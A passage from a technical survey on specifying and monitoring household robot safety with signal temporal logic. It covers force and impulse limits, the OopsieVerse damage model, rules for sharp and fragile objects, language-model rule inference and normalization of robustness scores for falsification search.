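A force limit can restrict the highest force, the time spent above a given force, or the impulse (force multiplied by time, in newton-seconds) delivered over a period.

| Limit | Formula | Household case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Peak | G(f ≤ F_peak) | A cup dropped on the counter |
| Sustained | G F[0,T] (f ≤ F_hold) | An egg squeezed in the gripper |
| Impulse | G(I ≤ I_max), where I is the integral of f over the last T seconds | A closed drawer pushed repeatedly against its stop |

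The dropped cup takes one hard impact and then rests, so only its peak force is notable. For the egg, suppose the peak limit is 50 N and the gripper holds it at 12 N for two seconds. This grip satisfies the peak rule. A sustained rule with F_hold = 10 N and T = 0.5 s requires the force to return to 10 N or less within half a second of any moment, and the grip violates it by 2 N.

Repeated short pushes on the drawer can satisfy both rules and still add up to a large impulse. Suppose the robot pushes at 40 N for 0.4 seconds, pauses for 0.1 seconds, and repeats this for 5 seconds. No push lasts long enough to break a half-second rule, but the ten pushes total 160 N·s, which exceeds a limit of, say, 100 N·s. STL has no integral, so the monitoring program must compute I and supply it as an extra signal. Chalupa and colleagues point to an extension of STL with integrals over sliding windows that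 could state such limits directly.

Mensah and Kress-Gazit found how much the choice of limit matters when two simulated VLAs turned on a stove and put a moka pot on it. They first required every contact force on the robot to stay below 140 N, a figure borrowed from a standard for collaborative robots. One policy broke the rule in 42 of its 49 successful runs and the other in 47 of 50, always while a finger was pressing the stove button. They then wrote a two-part rule:

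(f < 280) ∧ F[0,0.5] (f < 140)

Their operators use only past and current samples, so the monitor never has to wait for future ones. The second part therefore requires that the force was below 140 N at some point in the last half second. The new rule caught 15 and 12 runs, 14 and 9 of them for sustained presses and the rest for single-step spikes above 280 N.

A formula can also ignore force spikes shorter than a minimum duration. *SafeVLA-Bench* tested this with a minimum of two consecutive control steps, or 100 milliseconds, which removed 64% of the force violations in one group of simulated tasks and 30% in the other. Some of those spikes may have been simulator noise, but the impact of a dropped cup also lasts well under 100 milliseconds. A minimum duration therefore makes sense for the egg but would miss the cup's impact.

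### What the simulator records

Many monitors read the simulator once per robot action, often every 50 milliseconds. At that interval, a monitor that reads only the instantaneous force has about an 8% chance of catching a 4-millisecond impact. If a cup hits the counter between samples, the monitor records the cup in the air and then resting on the counter, with a contact force of about 3 N, the cup's weight. To fix this, the simulator can record the maximum and the running sum of the force over all its much shorter internal physics steps and pass both to the monitor.

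The recorded peak force may still be wrong. Johnson and colleagues distinguish event-driven simulation, which handles an impact as an instantaneous impulse, from time-stepping simulation, which treats all contact as impulses over small time steps. Neither method simulates the rise and fall of force during a real collision.

A cup weighing 0.3 kg that falls 20 cm lands at about 2 m/s, and stopping it takes an impulse of 0.6 N·s. If the solver stops the cup within one step, the average force is 600 N with a 1-millisecond step and 120 N with a 5-millisecond step. The same fall would therefore violate a peak limit of 200 N with the shorter step and satisfy it with the longer one, even though the impulse is the same. *SafeVLA-Bench* acknowledges a related problem in its own force results, because the physics engine MuJoCo resolves contact once per step, which smooths brief impacts and makes their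 magnitudes partly artificial.

For impacts, it seems better to limit the impulse, or the speed just before contact, which doesn't depend on the contact solver. *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2021) estimates the potential collision force from the robot's speed at the point of contact. The estimate ignores the direction of motion because the paper's human model is too simple to give a reliable direction, so it cannot distinguish a glancing touch from a direct hit at the same speed.

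### Adding up damage in OopsieVerse

The limits so far apply to any object in the same way, although 20 N means little to a saucepan and may finish a wineglass. Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIEVERSE*, convert forces into damage separately for each object. Every object, and the robot itself, starts with a health of 100 and loses some whenever a load exceeds what it tolerates. For mechanical damage, the program does the following at every physics step, for each rigid part of an object:

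1. It reads all contact forces on the part, and the part's acceleration.
2. It splits each force into a component along the direction of acceleration and a component across it, and adds up the magnitudes of each kind to get F_along and F_across.
3. It computes a weighted load, α F_along + β F_across.
4. It computes the damage as Λ × max(load − E, 0), where E is the part's threshold and Λ sets how fast damage grows above it.
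5. It subtracts the damage from the part's health. The object's health is that of its worst part.

The split is meant to separate impacts from squeezing. When a plate hits a counter, the force lines up with the plate's acceleration. A gripper crushing an egg from both sides applies large forces, but the egg hardly accelerates. If the egg does not accelerate at all, there is no direction to split along, and the result is undefined.

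The coefficients differ widely between objects:

| Object | α | β | E | Λ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wineglass | 1.0 | 0.5 | 15 | 100 |
| Beer bottle | 1.0 | 0.5 | 15 | 100 |
| Wine bottle | 1.0 | 0.5 | 50 | 100 |
| Coffee cup | 1.0 | 0.5 | 150 | 1 |
| Robot | 0.01 | 1.0 | 70 | 0.2 |

A 16 N impact exceeds the wineglass's threshold by 1 N and removes 100 points, which destroys the glass in a single physics step. The coffee cup loses no points up to 150 N, then one point per step for each newton above that. Impacts do almost no damage to the robot, but a steady sideways load of 80 N removes 2 points per step.

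Thermal damage grows with the number of degrees outside a tolerated range, which is −20 to 40 for the robot. Fluid damage depends on how many simulated liquid particles touch a part. A laptop takes no damage from up to 20 particles, but loses 5 points per step for each particle beyond that. Both models run only in the simulator OmniGibson, because the other supported simulator, RoboCasa, represents neither temperature nor liquids.

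The accompanying benchmark has 32 tasks, 17 in OmniGibson and 15 in RoboCasa, based on 21 designs. Most of them allow an unsafe shortcut, such as shelving a cereal box by shoving it into the glassware or pouring water carelessly next to a laptop.

Balaji and colleagues had people control the robot by hand, half the time with health bars on the screen and damaged objects tinted red. They trained policies on the recordings, ran each policy 30 times per task, and counted a completion as safe if every object's health stayed above 95. A policy trained on all the recordings wiped the countertop every time, but only 35% of its runs were safe. Policies did substantially better if their training data came only from people who had seen the health bars, or if a program had removed the harmful episodes or moments.

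Penalizing damage also worked in reinforcement learning, where a policy learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Safe completion rose from 13% to 33% for shelving the box and from 20% to 100% for moving a cup of water. For a policy trained from scratch to place a plate, it rose from almost 0% to over 80%. Without the penalty, that policy learned to drop the plate because that was the quickest way to get it closer to the counter.

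The VLA GR00T, tested without extra training, opened a microwave door in 92% of runs and did so without damage in 4%. Across four RoboCasa tasks, it averaged 73% completion and 18% safe completion, while the VLA π0 averaged 17.5% and 0%. Any damage made a run unsafe in these tests, a stricter standard than the health limit of 95 in the training experiments.

Balaji and colleagues moved two pairs of policies from simulation to a physical Franka arm, one pair for shelving the box and one for pouring water, and ran each policy 10 times. Policies trained without damage information toppled fragile objects, spilled on the laptop or otherwise behaved unsafely in 75% of runs, compared with 15% for policies trained on filtered episodes. That is a large difference even with only 20 runs on each side. Completion rates were similar, at 70% and 75%. However, the arm received object positions instead of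 camera images, and safety was judged by visible damage because health values can't be measured on real objects.

### Can damage serve as robustness?

Suppose a specification allows each object to lose at most 5 points of health. Subtracting an object's total damage from 5 gives a score that is negative only when the damage exceeds the limit. Unlike a minimum over time, this score accumulates damage, so ten damaging presses score worse than one.

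The score is constant across safe behavior, where a failure search usually begins. For example, a wineglass scores +5 whether it is untouched or takes a load of 14 N. The joined score described earlier suggests a fix, which is to use distance until contact, then the unused part of the threshold (E minus the load) until damage begins, and the accumulated damage after that. Balaji and colleagues used damage for training and evaluation but did not run a failure search with it, so this combination remains a proposal.

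A damage score also lacks the guarantee that Fainekos and Pappas proved for ordinary robustness, that any trace within the margin of the original gets the same verdict. When the force is at the threshold, a remaining budget of 5 points allows an extra 5 N for one step on the coffee cup, but only 0.05 N on the wineglass. The total also depends on the simulator's step length, because the formula adds damage at every step without multiplying by that length. Halving the step would double the damage from the same steady press.

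The paper's version for constrained learning applies the budget to expected damage, so a single run can exceed it. If we ignore the discounting of later damage, a policy that destroys a laptop in one run out of twenty and does no other damage averages 5 points per run, which is within a budget of 5. A safety specification should probably apply the budget to every run.

The hand-set coefficients are the weakest part. It is hard to see why a wine bottle should withstand more than three times the load of a beer bottle. Balaji and colleagues describe their models as approximations and suggest starting from the values for a similar object and tuning them slightly. They report no comparison with the forces at which real objects break. In the hardware trials, a policy trained to avoid simulated damage knocked over fewer real bottles. This supports the damage signal in general but does not test any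 particular threshold. The coefficients will also partly determine the results of any search that ranks failures by damage.

### Forces measured on real arms

Little published work checks STL formulas against forces measured on a physical arm. The stove-button results above come from simulation, and *SafeVLA-Bench* leaves calibrated force sensing on hardware to future work. *Optimizing Demonstrated Robot Manipulation Skills for Temporal Logic Constraints* (2022) lists joint torques among the signals a formula may use, but its introductory example is about visiting one region and avoiding another. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, cite a 2019 paper by Lin and Baras, on monitoring with metric interval temporal logic, as a successful application to robotic manipulators. They cite it for runtime monitoring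 in general, not for force limits.

Moving these formulas to hardware would take more than new thresholds. Mensah and Kress-Gazit point out that physical sensors report at different times and with different delays, which matters for a rule about the 0.2 seconds after first touch. A simulator also gives the force at each contact, whereas a wrist force sensor measures only the total. When two fingers squeeze an egg, their forces on the hand cancel and the wrist sensor measures little more than the egg's weight, so the egg rule needs sensors in the fingers.

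## Rules about sharp, fragile and hot objects

Balaji and colleagues set a separate damage threshold for each object. Household rules more often cover a whole category, such as anything sharp, fragile or hot. A monitor for such a rule needs precise conditions to check and a way to identify the objects they apply to.

### "Handle knives carefully", clause by clause

A designer can write at least five parts of careful knife handling as conditions on a trace. In the table below, d is the distance from the blade to the nearest point on a person, θ is the angle between the direction the blade points and the direction to that person, and v is the speed of the tip. The numbers are invented.

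| Clause | Condition at every moment | What the monitor has to know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance | robot holds knife → d ≥ 0.30 m | Where the handle ends and the blade begins |
| Direction | robot holds knife and d < 1 m → θ ≥ 60° | Which way the blade points |
| Speed | robot holds knife → v ≤ 0.25 m/s | The speed of the tip as well as the wrist |
| Handover | person grips knife → their fingers touch only the handle | Where the person's fingers are |
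| Setting down | robot lets go → a person has the knife, or it lies flat on an allowed surface at least 0.05 m from the edge | The outline of every surface, and which ones are allowed |

The speed clause has to limit the speed of the object's tip. If the wrist moves at 0.10 m/s while turning at 1 radian per second, and the tip is 0.25 m from the wrist, the tip can reach 0.35 m/s. A limit on wrist speed would allow this motion.

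*Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety filter, a program that corrects a robot's commands before the robot carries them out. The filter limits how fast the robot may approach a forbidden region according to its distance from that region, instead of setting one fixed limit. It uses a number h that is zero at the region's edge and grows with distance from it. In the demonstration, the robot may normally reduce h at a rate of up to h², but only up to h²/4 when it has to be cautious. The paper gives holding a knife as one reason for caution.

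The clauses also conflict, because the distance clause forbids any handover. Exempting the whole person would allow the blade near their face. Exempting only the receiving hand is safer, but then the monitor has to distinguish that hand from the rest of the body. A robot that carries the knife by the handle also can't easily offer the handle to the person, so it has to change its grip or put the knife down for them to pick up.

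The distance and direction clauses should apply only when the blade is exposed, but the setting-down clause should apply to any knife, because a child might pull off the sheath. The required distance might also rise from 0.30 m for an adult to 1 m for a child. A blade 0.62 m away would then have a margin of +0.32 m for an adult and −0.38 m for a child. The direction clause should change too, since pointing the blade at the floor is fine beside a standing adult but not above a toddler.

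The five clauses leave out part of what people mean by "carefully." A robot could satisfy all of them while slowly turning a knife over in front of someone who finds it frightening, or while carrying the knife when a sensible person would have waited for a child to leave. The distance clause is also violated when someone walks up to a robot that is standing still, although the robot did nothing. A designer could instead require only that the robot stop and not move closer, but that is a decision about who is responsible for keeping the distance, which the English rule doesn't specify.

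### For every sharp object

The distance clause should cover scissors and peelers as well as knives. With O as the set of objects in the kitchen, the general rule is

∀x ∈ O: sharp(x) → G(held(x) → d(x) ≥ 0.30)

Because O is finite, the rule is shorthand for a conjunction with one part per object. If O contains a knife, scissors, a peeler, a spoon and a mug, the parts for the spoon and the mug hold automatically because neither is sharp. Suppose the robot moves the knife, scissors and peeler during a run, and their smallest distances from a person are 0.38, 0.45 and 0.71 m, respectively. The margins are then 0.08, 0.15 and 0.41 m. A conjunction's score is the smallest margin among its parts, so the rule scores 0.08 m. A useful monitor also reports that the knife produced this score.

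"There is" takes the largest score instead. For "every hot pan must end up on some heatproof surface", a program scores each pan by its best surface and then takes the lowest of those scores. If there are no sharp objects, a rule about every sharp object takes the minimum of an empty set, which is infinite by convention. This is vacuous satisfaction, where a run satisfies a rule only because the situation the rule governs never arose. A monitor should report it as "not applicable" instead of as a pass.

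Plain STL can express the written-out version for a fixed list of objects. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) explains that STL can't handle a camera stream in which the number of objects varies from frame to frame. Timed quality temporal logic (TQTL), designed for vision systems such as those in self-driving cars, adds "for all" and "there is" over the objects in each frame. A formula can refer to an object's tracking number, its class and the detector's confidence in that class. Later extensions add regions of space, such as the overlap between two bounding boxes.

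The computation needed to check a formula grows exponentially with the number of object variables in it. With ten objects, a rule about pairs has 100 combinations to check and a rule about triples has 1,000. Simple rules are still fast to check. Balakrishnan and colleagues measured about 7 microseconds per frame with two objects and about half a millisecond with ten.

### ManipVerse, a catalog of object properties

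Somebody has to supply the predicate sharp(x). *SafeManip* takes such properties from ManipVerse, a catalog that classifies objects in four independent ways, or facets:

| Facet | What it records | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kind | What the thing is | meat, which is a kind of food |
| Hazard | What harm it can cause | contamination |
| Affordance | What one can do with it | microwavable |
| Role | What part it plays in a task | movable object, or heating fixture |

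Each facet is a tree that runs from general to specific, as in the dictionary database WordNet. An entry attaches at the most specific point that fits, so a rule about food also covers meat. An entry can appear at several points in the same tree.

The ManipVerse catalog has 262 entries: 220 object categories and 42 fixture classes. It has 60 properties and 1,569 links between entries and properties, or about six per entry. Some properties came from the simulator's own data, and others came from fixed common-sense rules, such as that uncooked meat is raw. The rest were added with help from a language model and checked against real settings.

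Every property describes a single object, but many hazards involve two. *SafeManip* builds rules for pairs by combining properties. One of its examples forbids running a heating fixture with non-cookable contents, which could be written as

G ∀f ∀x: heats(f) ∧ inside(x, f) ∧ ¬cookable(x) → ¬on(f)

With three heating appliances and 40 non-cookable objects, this one line covers 120 pairs. It works only if the properties are specific enough. Aluminum foil is safe in an oven but can spark in a microwave, so a rule about foil needs to distinguish between kinds of heating.

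None of the ten rule templates in *SafeManip* concerns sharp objects, so the knife clauses would be an addition. Its requirement for fragile objects is modest. When the robot places one, at most two other objects may be within 1 cm of it at the same height.

### When objects appear, vanish or change

The formula for sharp objects fixes the set O at the start of the run. If a glass breaks, its shards are new sharp objects that the formula doesn't cover. Moving the quantifier inside "always" solves this, because the monitor then looks up the current objects at every step:

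G ∀x ∈ O(t): sharp(x) ∧ held(x) → d(x) ≥ 0.30

Disappearing objects cause a different problem. Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, extend TQTL to a spatial logic in which any basic statement about the distance or class of an absent object is false. If a knife drops out of view during a run, the verdict then depends on the wording:

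| Wording | Verdict when the knife vanishes |
| --- | --- |
| At every moment, each knife now in view is at least 0.30 m away | Satisfied, as there is nothing to check |
| Each knife in view at the start is always at least 0.30 m away | Violated |
| Each knife in view at the start is never less than 0.30 m away | Satisfied |

All three sound like the same rule in English. "Satisfied" seems the wrong verdict for a knife rule, since the robot may still be holding the knife.

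An object's properties can also change while it stays in view. Suppose a hot pan must be at least 1 m from a child, and "hot" means 50 °C or more. If the pan heats up while standing 0.40 m from the child, the rule doesn't apply at 49 °C but has a margin of −0.60 m at 50 °C. The robot's mistake was turning on the burner, and counting the pan as hot from that moment would place the violation at that step.

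Contamination spreads from object to object. In *SafeManip*, "raw" is a fixed property from the catalog, while "contaminated" is a state that the monitor updates during the run:

1. Raw meat touches a cutting board for more than 20 consecutive steps, or one second.
2. The monitor marks a spot on the board at the point of contact, about the size of the part that touched it. The spot moves with the board.
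3. A plate that touches the board inside that spot for more than a second becomes contaminated too.
4. The robot picks up contamination in the same way, and from then on it may not touch anything clean for more than a second until it has been sanitized.

The kitchen simulator RoboCasa has no cleaning skill, so "sanitized" is always false there and contamination never goes away. The one-second allowance filters out brief touches, but in a real kitchen a brief touch can transfer bacteria.

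### A wrong label removes an object from the rule

Suppose the knife passes 0.25 m from a person, 0.05 m closer than the rule allows, but a detector has labeled it a spoon. The rule now covers only the scissors and the peeler, which have margins of 0.15 and 0.41 m, so the score is +0.15. A failure search would discard this scene as safe. The opposite error, a spoon labeled as a knife, produces a false counterexample, which an engineer will notice on replaying it. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) lists omitted constraints among the failures of "semantic safety" because they can make an otherwise plausible run unsafe.

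Checking reported violations can't reveal that a rule missed an object. People reviewed all 81 violations that the *SafeManip* monitor found in human demonstrations, plus 19 cases it had passed, and confirmed every verdict, but an object that a rule never covered would appear in neither group. On LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, the program assigns properties to objects by matching category names, and no object has the property "raw", so the contamination rule never applies. A monitor should therefore report how many objects each rule matched.

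The wording of a rule also determines what happens when a label is missing. The knife rule applies only to objects labeled "sharp", so it misses a sharp object without that label, whereas the heating rule applies to any object not labeled "cookable". Applying the knife rule to "every object not known to be blunt" would make it cover unlabeled objects too, but would cause more false alarms. *From Words to Safety* (2025), which tests a safety filter for robot navigation, has a separate failure category for runs in which overcautious perception enlarges the forbidden area until the robot can't reach its goal.

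Labels can be wrong for only part of a run. Hekmatnejad and colleagues show street images in which a detector labels the same person a cyclist in two frames and a pedestrian in the next. They also cite the fatal 2018 accident in Tempe, Arizona, where an Uber test car's sensors detected a pedestrian but its software did not settle on one class for her and so could not predict her path. One of their formulas requires every new object to receive a class within a second and keep that class until it disappears. In a kitchen, this rule should apply to an object's kind but not to states such as "hot". The check needs no correct labels, but it misses consistent errors, such as a knife labelled a spoon in every frame.

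### Somewhat fragile

A thick mug is less fragile than a wineglass but more fragile than an iron pan. Suppose each object has a fragility μ between 0 and 1, and the robot presses on a mug with 35 N. The table compares four ways to score this for two nearly equal values of μ. The first three use a limit of 20 N for fragile objects.

| Method | Score at μ = 0.45 | Score at μ = 0.55 |
| --- | --- | --- |
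| Fragile if μ ≥ 0.5, otherwise exempt | rule does not apply | −15 N |
| Larger of 0.5 − μ and the force margin | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| μ times the force margin | −6.75 N | −8.25 N |
| Limit that falls with μ, from 60 N to 10 N | +2.5 N | −2.5 N |

True-or-false membership makes the score jump. The second method, which is what STL does if μ is treated as another signal, gives a 15 N excess a score of only −0.05. Multiplying by μ applies the 20 N limit even to an iron pan with μ = 0.05. It also distorts the minimum over objects. A wineglass with μ = 1 and 5 N to spare scores 5, while a sturdy pot with μ = 0.1 and 10 N to spare scores 1, so the search would concentrate on the pot.

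A force limit that decreases as fragility increases seems best. The score stays in newtons, and an error of 0.1 in μ shifts it by 5 N instead of removing the object from the rule. This gives each object its own threshold, as in the damage model of Balaji and colleagues.

The method doesn't suit a detector's confidence, which is a different quantity from μ. If a detector is 60% sure that an object is a wineglass, setting μ to 0.6 gives a limit of 30 N, three times the limit for a wineglass. When the label is uncertain, it is safer to use the strictest limit among the plausible labels. Perception logics such as that of Hekmatnejad and colleagues can use confidence only by comparing it with a constant or another confidence, and the result is still true or false.

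### Language models that choose the rules

Writing rules by hand for every pair of objects is tedious, so several groups have used language models to infer them from the scene. Brunke and colleagues give a model the list of objects and the item in the robot's hand. For each object, the model outputs whether the robot may move the item above, under or around that object, and whether caution is needed. It also outputs whether the robot may rotate the item. All outputs are yes or no, though the researchers note that finer grades are possible.

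They tested the answers against more than 50 constraints they had written themselves. Asking for everything at once found 78% of these constraints, and only 29% of the model's answers were correct. Asking one question at a time raised the figures to 99% and 60%. These higher figures are probably optimistic, because they adjusted the prompt until it was accurate enough on their validation data. The errors with this method are mostly unnecessary constraints, which are safer than missing ones.

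When a person controlled a physical arm carrying a knife near balloons and paper towels, the arm violated at least one constraint in 49% of time steps without a filter, 31% with a filter that only prevented collisions, and 0% with the full filter. These percentages count violations of the constraints the model had inferred, so they don't show whether it inferred the right ones. The knife scene also contained no people.

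*RoboSafe* (2025) uses a vision-language model to guard a robot that another model controls. Before each action, the guard lists the visible objects with attributes such as "isSharp" and writes short true-or-false checks in Python. One check tests whether the robot is holding a knife, a fork or a hammer. If a check detects a risk, the program blocks the action. These checks can account for context that a fixed rule misses. For instance, turning on a microwave is safe with food inside but dangerous with a fork inside. Other checks cover order and timing, such as whether the robot turns off a stove within two steps of turning it on.

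In the AI2-THOR household simulator, averaged over three kinds of controlling program, the results were:

| Test | No guard | With RoboSafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous instructions carried out | 84% | 5% |
| Safe plans for long tasks with timing hazards | 10% | 37% |
| Harmless instructions completed | 96% | 89% |

A competing guard, ThinkSafe, let through only 8% of dangerous instructions but cut the completion rate for harmless ones to 24%. In a physical trial, *RoboSafe* stopped a small arm that had picked up a knife and was about to swing it around. RoboSafe's weak point is its memory, which stores new checks if they run without errors, even if they are wrong. A list of object names also leaves out anything its writers didn't think of, such as a box cutter.

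Choosing from a fixed list of rules is hard as well. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning*, trained a small network to pick which of 93 written rules apply. The network scores each rule and keeps those above a cutoff. On 150 new combinations of task and scene, it found 37% of the applicable rules, and 40% of its choices were correct. It chose exactly the right set in 4 cases. Picking the rules whose text was most similar to the scene found 24% of the applicable rules.

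A larger vision-language model that inspected the finished plan did much better. In 30 new scenes, it supplied about 98% of the missing rules and judged 90% to 98% of plans correctly, depending on the model. On a real robot, the full system moved scissors out of the way before putting a roll of tape on a shelf.

For a failure search, these results favor using a language model to draft the rules once, having a person review them, and then keeping them fixed. If the model chose new rules for every scene, scores would not be comparable between scenes. The search would also miss failures in scenes where the model left out the relevant rule, because those failures would score as safe.

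## Experiments on combining distances, forces and angles in one score

A search with fixed rules still needs a single score for each run, but the rules for handling a knife involve different quantities. For example, the robot might have to keep the blade at least 0.30 m from the person, tilt it no more than 30° from level, and grip the handle with no more than 40 N. If the smallest margins in a run are 0.08 m, 5° and 4 N, the run's score is the smallest of the three numbers, which depends on the units. With distance in metres, the score is the distance margin, 0.08. With distance in centimetres, that margin becomes 8, and the score is the force margin, 4.

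| How the margins are expressed | Distance | Tilt | Grip force | Smallest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meters, radians, newtons | 0.08 | 0.087 | 4 | Distance |
| Centimeters, radians, newtons | 8 | 0.087 | 4 | Tilt |
| Divided by the limit | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.10 | Force |
| Divided by the operating range (2 m, 180°, 70 N) | 0.040 | 0.028 | 0.057 | Tilt |

The run satisfies the specification in every row, because scaling a margin by a positive number never changes its sign. But the search tries to reduce whichever margin is smallest. In the first row, it would move the person closer to the robot's route, and the force margin could shrink from 4 N to 0.1 N without affecting the score. In the third row, it would look for scenes in which the gripper squeezes harder.

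### The scale problem and the bandit method

When a rule combines quantities of different sizes, one can mask what the others contribute to the robustness. Zhang and colleagues call this the scale problem. Their example is a car whose speed must be above 20 whenever its engine runs above 4000 revolutions per minute (rpm). The score of this implication at each moment is the larger of 4000 − rpm and speed − 20. At 3000 rpm and a speed of 30, these are 1000 and 10, so small changes in speed have no effect on the score. Measuring engine speed in revolutions per hour would turn the 1000 into 60,000.

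Using multiplication and addition in place of the minimum and maximum doesn't solve the problem either, so Zhang and colleagues stopped combining the margins. A run violates "p and q" if it violates either one, so a program can attack one clause at a time. Choosing the clause is a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find out which of several slot machines pays best while playing them. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. Each attempt has four steps:

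1. Choose a clause, favoring those with a high average reward but sometimes trying the others.
2. Ask the optimizer for a new input, based only on earlier attempts at that clause.
3. Simulate the input and compute the clause's margin.
4. Update the clause's reward, which is (highest margin so far − latest margin) / highest margin so far.

The division in step 4 cancels the units. If the distance margin has fallen from 0.40 m to 0.08 m, its reward is 0.8, and it would be the same in centimeters. If the force margin has fallen from 5 N to 4 N, its reward is 0.2. The better of the two versions they tested chooses the clause with the highest value of

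average reward + c √(2 ln(k − 1) / N),

where k is the number of the current attempt, N is how often the program has already tried that clause, and c is a constant. The second term is larger for neglected clauses, so the program eventually returns to them.

An "or" rule is violated only when both sides fail at the same moment, so the program scores the chosen side only at moments when the other side is already false. This works if each side is easy to violate on its own. Otherwise there may be no such moments to score.

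### What happened when the units changed

Zhang and colleagues compared the bandit with Breach, an established falsification tool, using the same optimizer in both. They started with 11 rules for three simulated systems: a car's automatic transmission, an engine's fuel control, and a magnet that a neural-network controller holds above an electromagnet. Varying a constant in each rule gave them 60 rules. For a second set of 60, they took 15 of these rules and made four versions of each, multiplying one output signal and the matching constants by powers of ten. They ran each method 30 times on every rule.

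One group of rules required the car to stay below a given speed and below 4780 rpm. The table shows the average number of successful searches out of 30, over five versions of this rule.

| Speed multiplied by | Breach | Bandit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 29.6 | 29.4 |
| 1 | 11.2 | 28.0 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 27.6 |
| 1000 | 0.2 | 28.0 |

The bandit's results barely change with the units, while Breach goes from almost always succeeding to almost never. An engineer might multiply the speed by 10 to put the signals on a similar scale, since the speed limits would then be around 1350, closer to the 4780 rpm limit, but doing so made Breach much worse. Zhang and colleagues found that Breach was now searching for ways to exceed 4780 rpm, which this car cannot do. Dividing the speed by 100 made the scales far more unequal, but it kept Breach working on the clause that could be violated.

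A common scale therefore helps only if the robot can actually violate the clause that looks closest to its limit. If the force limit is 40 N and the gripper's motor can't exert more than 38 N, the force margin can't fall below 2 N. A search that divides margins by their limits would still start with the force clause and could waste many simulations on it.

On the 60 rules with their original units, the bandit's average was higher than Breach's in all 11 groups. For the full group of speed and rpm rules, it was 28.2 against Breach's 14.1, but for one group of fuel-control rules it was only 16.4 against 14.4. Some of the bandit's advantage therefore comes from dividing its attempts between clauses, even where the units cause little trouble. The published method handles two clauses. Extending it to the knife's three clauses looks simple if they are joined by "and", because bandit algorithms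 accept any number of choices, but how to extend it to nested rules is less obvious.

### Other formulas for the score

Most other proposals keep a single score and change its formula. In this table, m is a clause's margin in its own unit, R is the width of its signal's operating range, and η = m/R. The formulas are for clauses joined by "and", except in the last row.

| Method | Score | Is the sign preserved? |
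| --- | --- | --- |
| Range normalization | Smallest η | Yes |
| Effective-range scaling | Smallest m, divided by the largest value that margin can take | No, every violation scores 0 |
| Squashing | Smallest tanh(m) | Yes |
| Arithmetic-geometric mean, all n clauses satisfied | ((1 + η₁) × … × (1 + ηₙ))^(1/n) − 1 | Yes |
| Arithmetic-geometric mean, some clause violated | Sum of the negative η, divided by n | Yes |
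| Additive, all clauses satisfied | 1 / (1/m₁ + … + 1/mₙ) | Yes, the program stores the verdict separately |
| Plain average over time | Mean of m | No |

Chalupa and colleagues point out that the maximum of margins in different units has no direct physical meaning, and suggest normalizing by known operating bounds. The normalized score keeps a version of the guarantee that Fainekos and Pappas proved. A score of 0.028 means that the verdict cannot change unless some signal moves by at least 2.8% of its range, which is 5.6 cm, 5° or 1.9 N. However, someone has to choose the ranges, and a wide range makes a margin look small. If the force range were extended to 600 N to include collisions, the 4 N margin would become 0.007 and the search would focus on the force clause.

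In *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models*, Peltomäki and Porres (2025) train one neural network to predict an input's score and another to generate inputs that should score zero. They scale the scores to make them easier to learn. In their example, a car must either stay below a speed of 50 for 10 seconds or exceed 2700 rpm at some point within 30 seconds. The car reaches a speed of 5 and 1000 rpm, so the margins are 45 and −1700, and the "or" requirement takes the larger one. Dividing 45 by 2100, the largest possible margin of either clause, gives 0.02, which makes the car seem close to violating the requirement. Dividing it by 50, the largest possible margin of the speed clause, gives a more sensible 0.9.

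This doesn't remove the masking, because the method picks the deciding clause in the original units before dividing by the signal's range. In the knife example, distance still determines the score, which is 0.08/1.70, or 0.047. If the margins in another run were 0.10 m and 4° (0.070 radians), tilt would determine the score, which would be 4/30, or 0.13. The scaled score would nearly triple even though the unscaled one would fall from 0.08 to 0.07. The method also needs the signal ranges in advance, and it can't show which of two violations is larger.

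Squashing replaces each margin with a number between −1 and 1. *Learning Model Checking and the Kernel Trick for Signal Temporal Logic* (2022) does this with the tanh function. If a signal stays between −3 and 3, the predicates "x is at least 10" and "x is at least 10,000,000" are both always false, but their margins differ enormously. After squashing, both are close to −1, so extreme values distort the learning less.

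Squashing the margins with tanh does not by itself fix the scale problem. Because tanh is an increasing function, the smallest margin stays the smallest, and the final score is the tanh of the old one. Squashing also creates a plateau at large margins, since 20 N and 30 N both become exactly 1 in double-precision arithmetic. A designer could first divide each margin by its own range, but the division, not the squashing, would then fix the masking.

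### Scores that use every clause

*Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2019) replaces the minimum and maximum with averages of normalized margins. If the three knife margins occur at the same moment, the averaged score is 0.042. If the force margin drops from 4 N to 2 N, the score falls to 0.032, while the smallest normalized margin is still the tilt's, at 0.028. A search using the averaged score can therefore detect progress on any clause.

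Mehdipour and colleagues prove that the sign of the score always agrees with that of ordinary robustness. Its size no longer measures how far the signals can change before the verdict changes. A score of 0.042 doesn't mean that every signal can move by 4.2% of its range, because the tilt has only 2.8% left. If the distance margin shrinks towards zero while the other two stay the same, the score approaches 0.028, then jumps to 0 when the distance margin reaches zero. For "always", the formula averages over time steps in the same way, so a violation lasting one step out of 200 counts for only 1/200 of its size.

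In *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic*, the same researchers (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2019) tested a continuous-time version on a car that had to stay within 4000 rpm and a speed of 100 for 30 seconds. A search using this version needed an average of 56 evaluations to find its first violation, compared with 35 for the standard score, but the worst run it found exceeded the limits by more in total, counting both signals over the whole run. They did not normalize the standard score, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of averaging from that of scaling.

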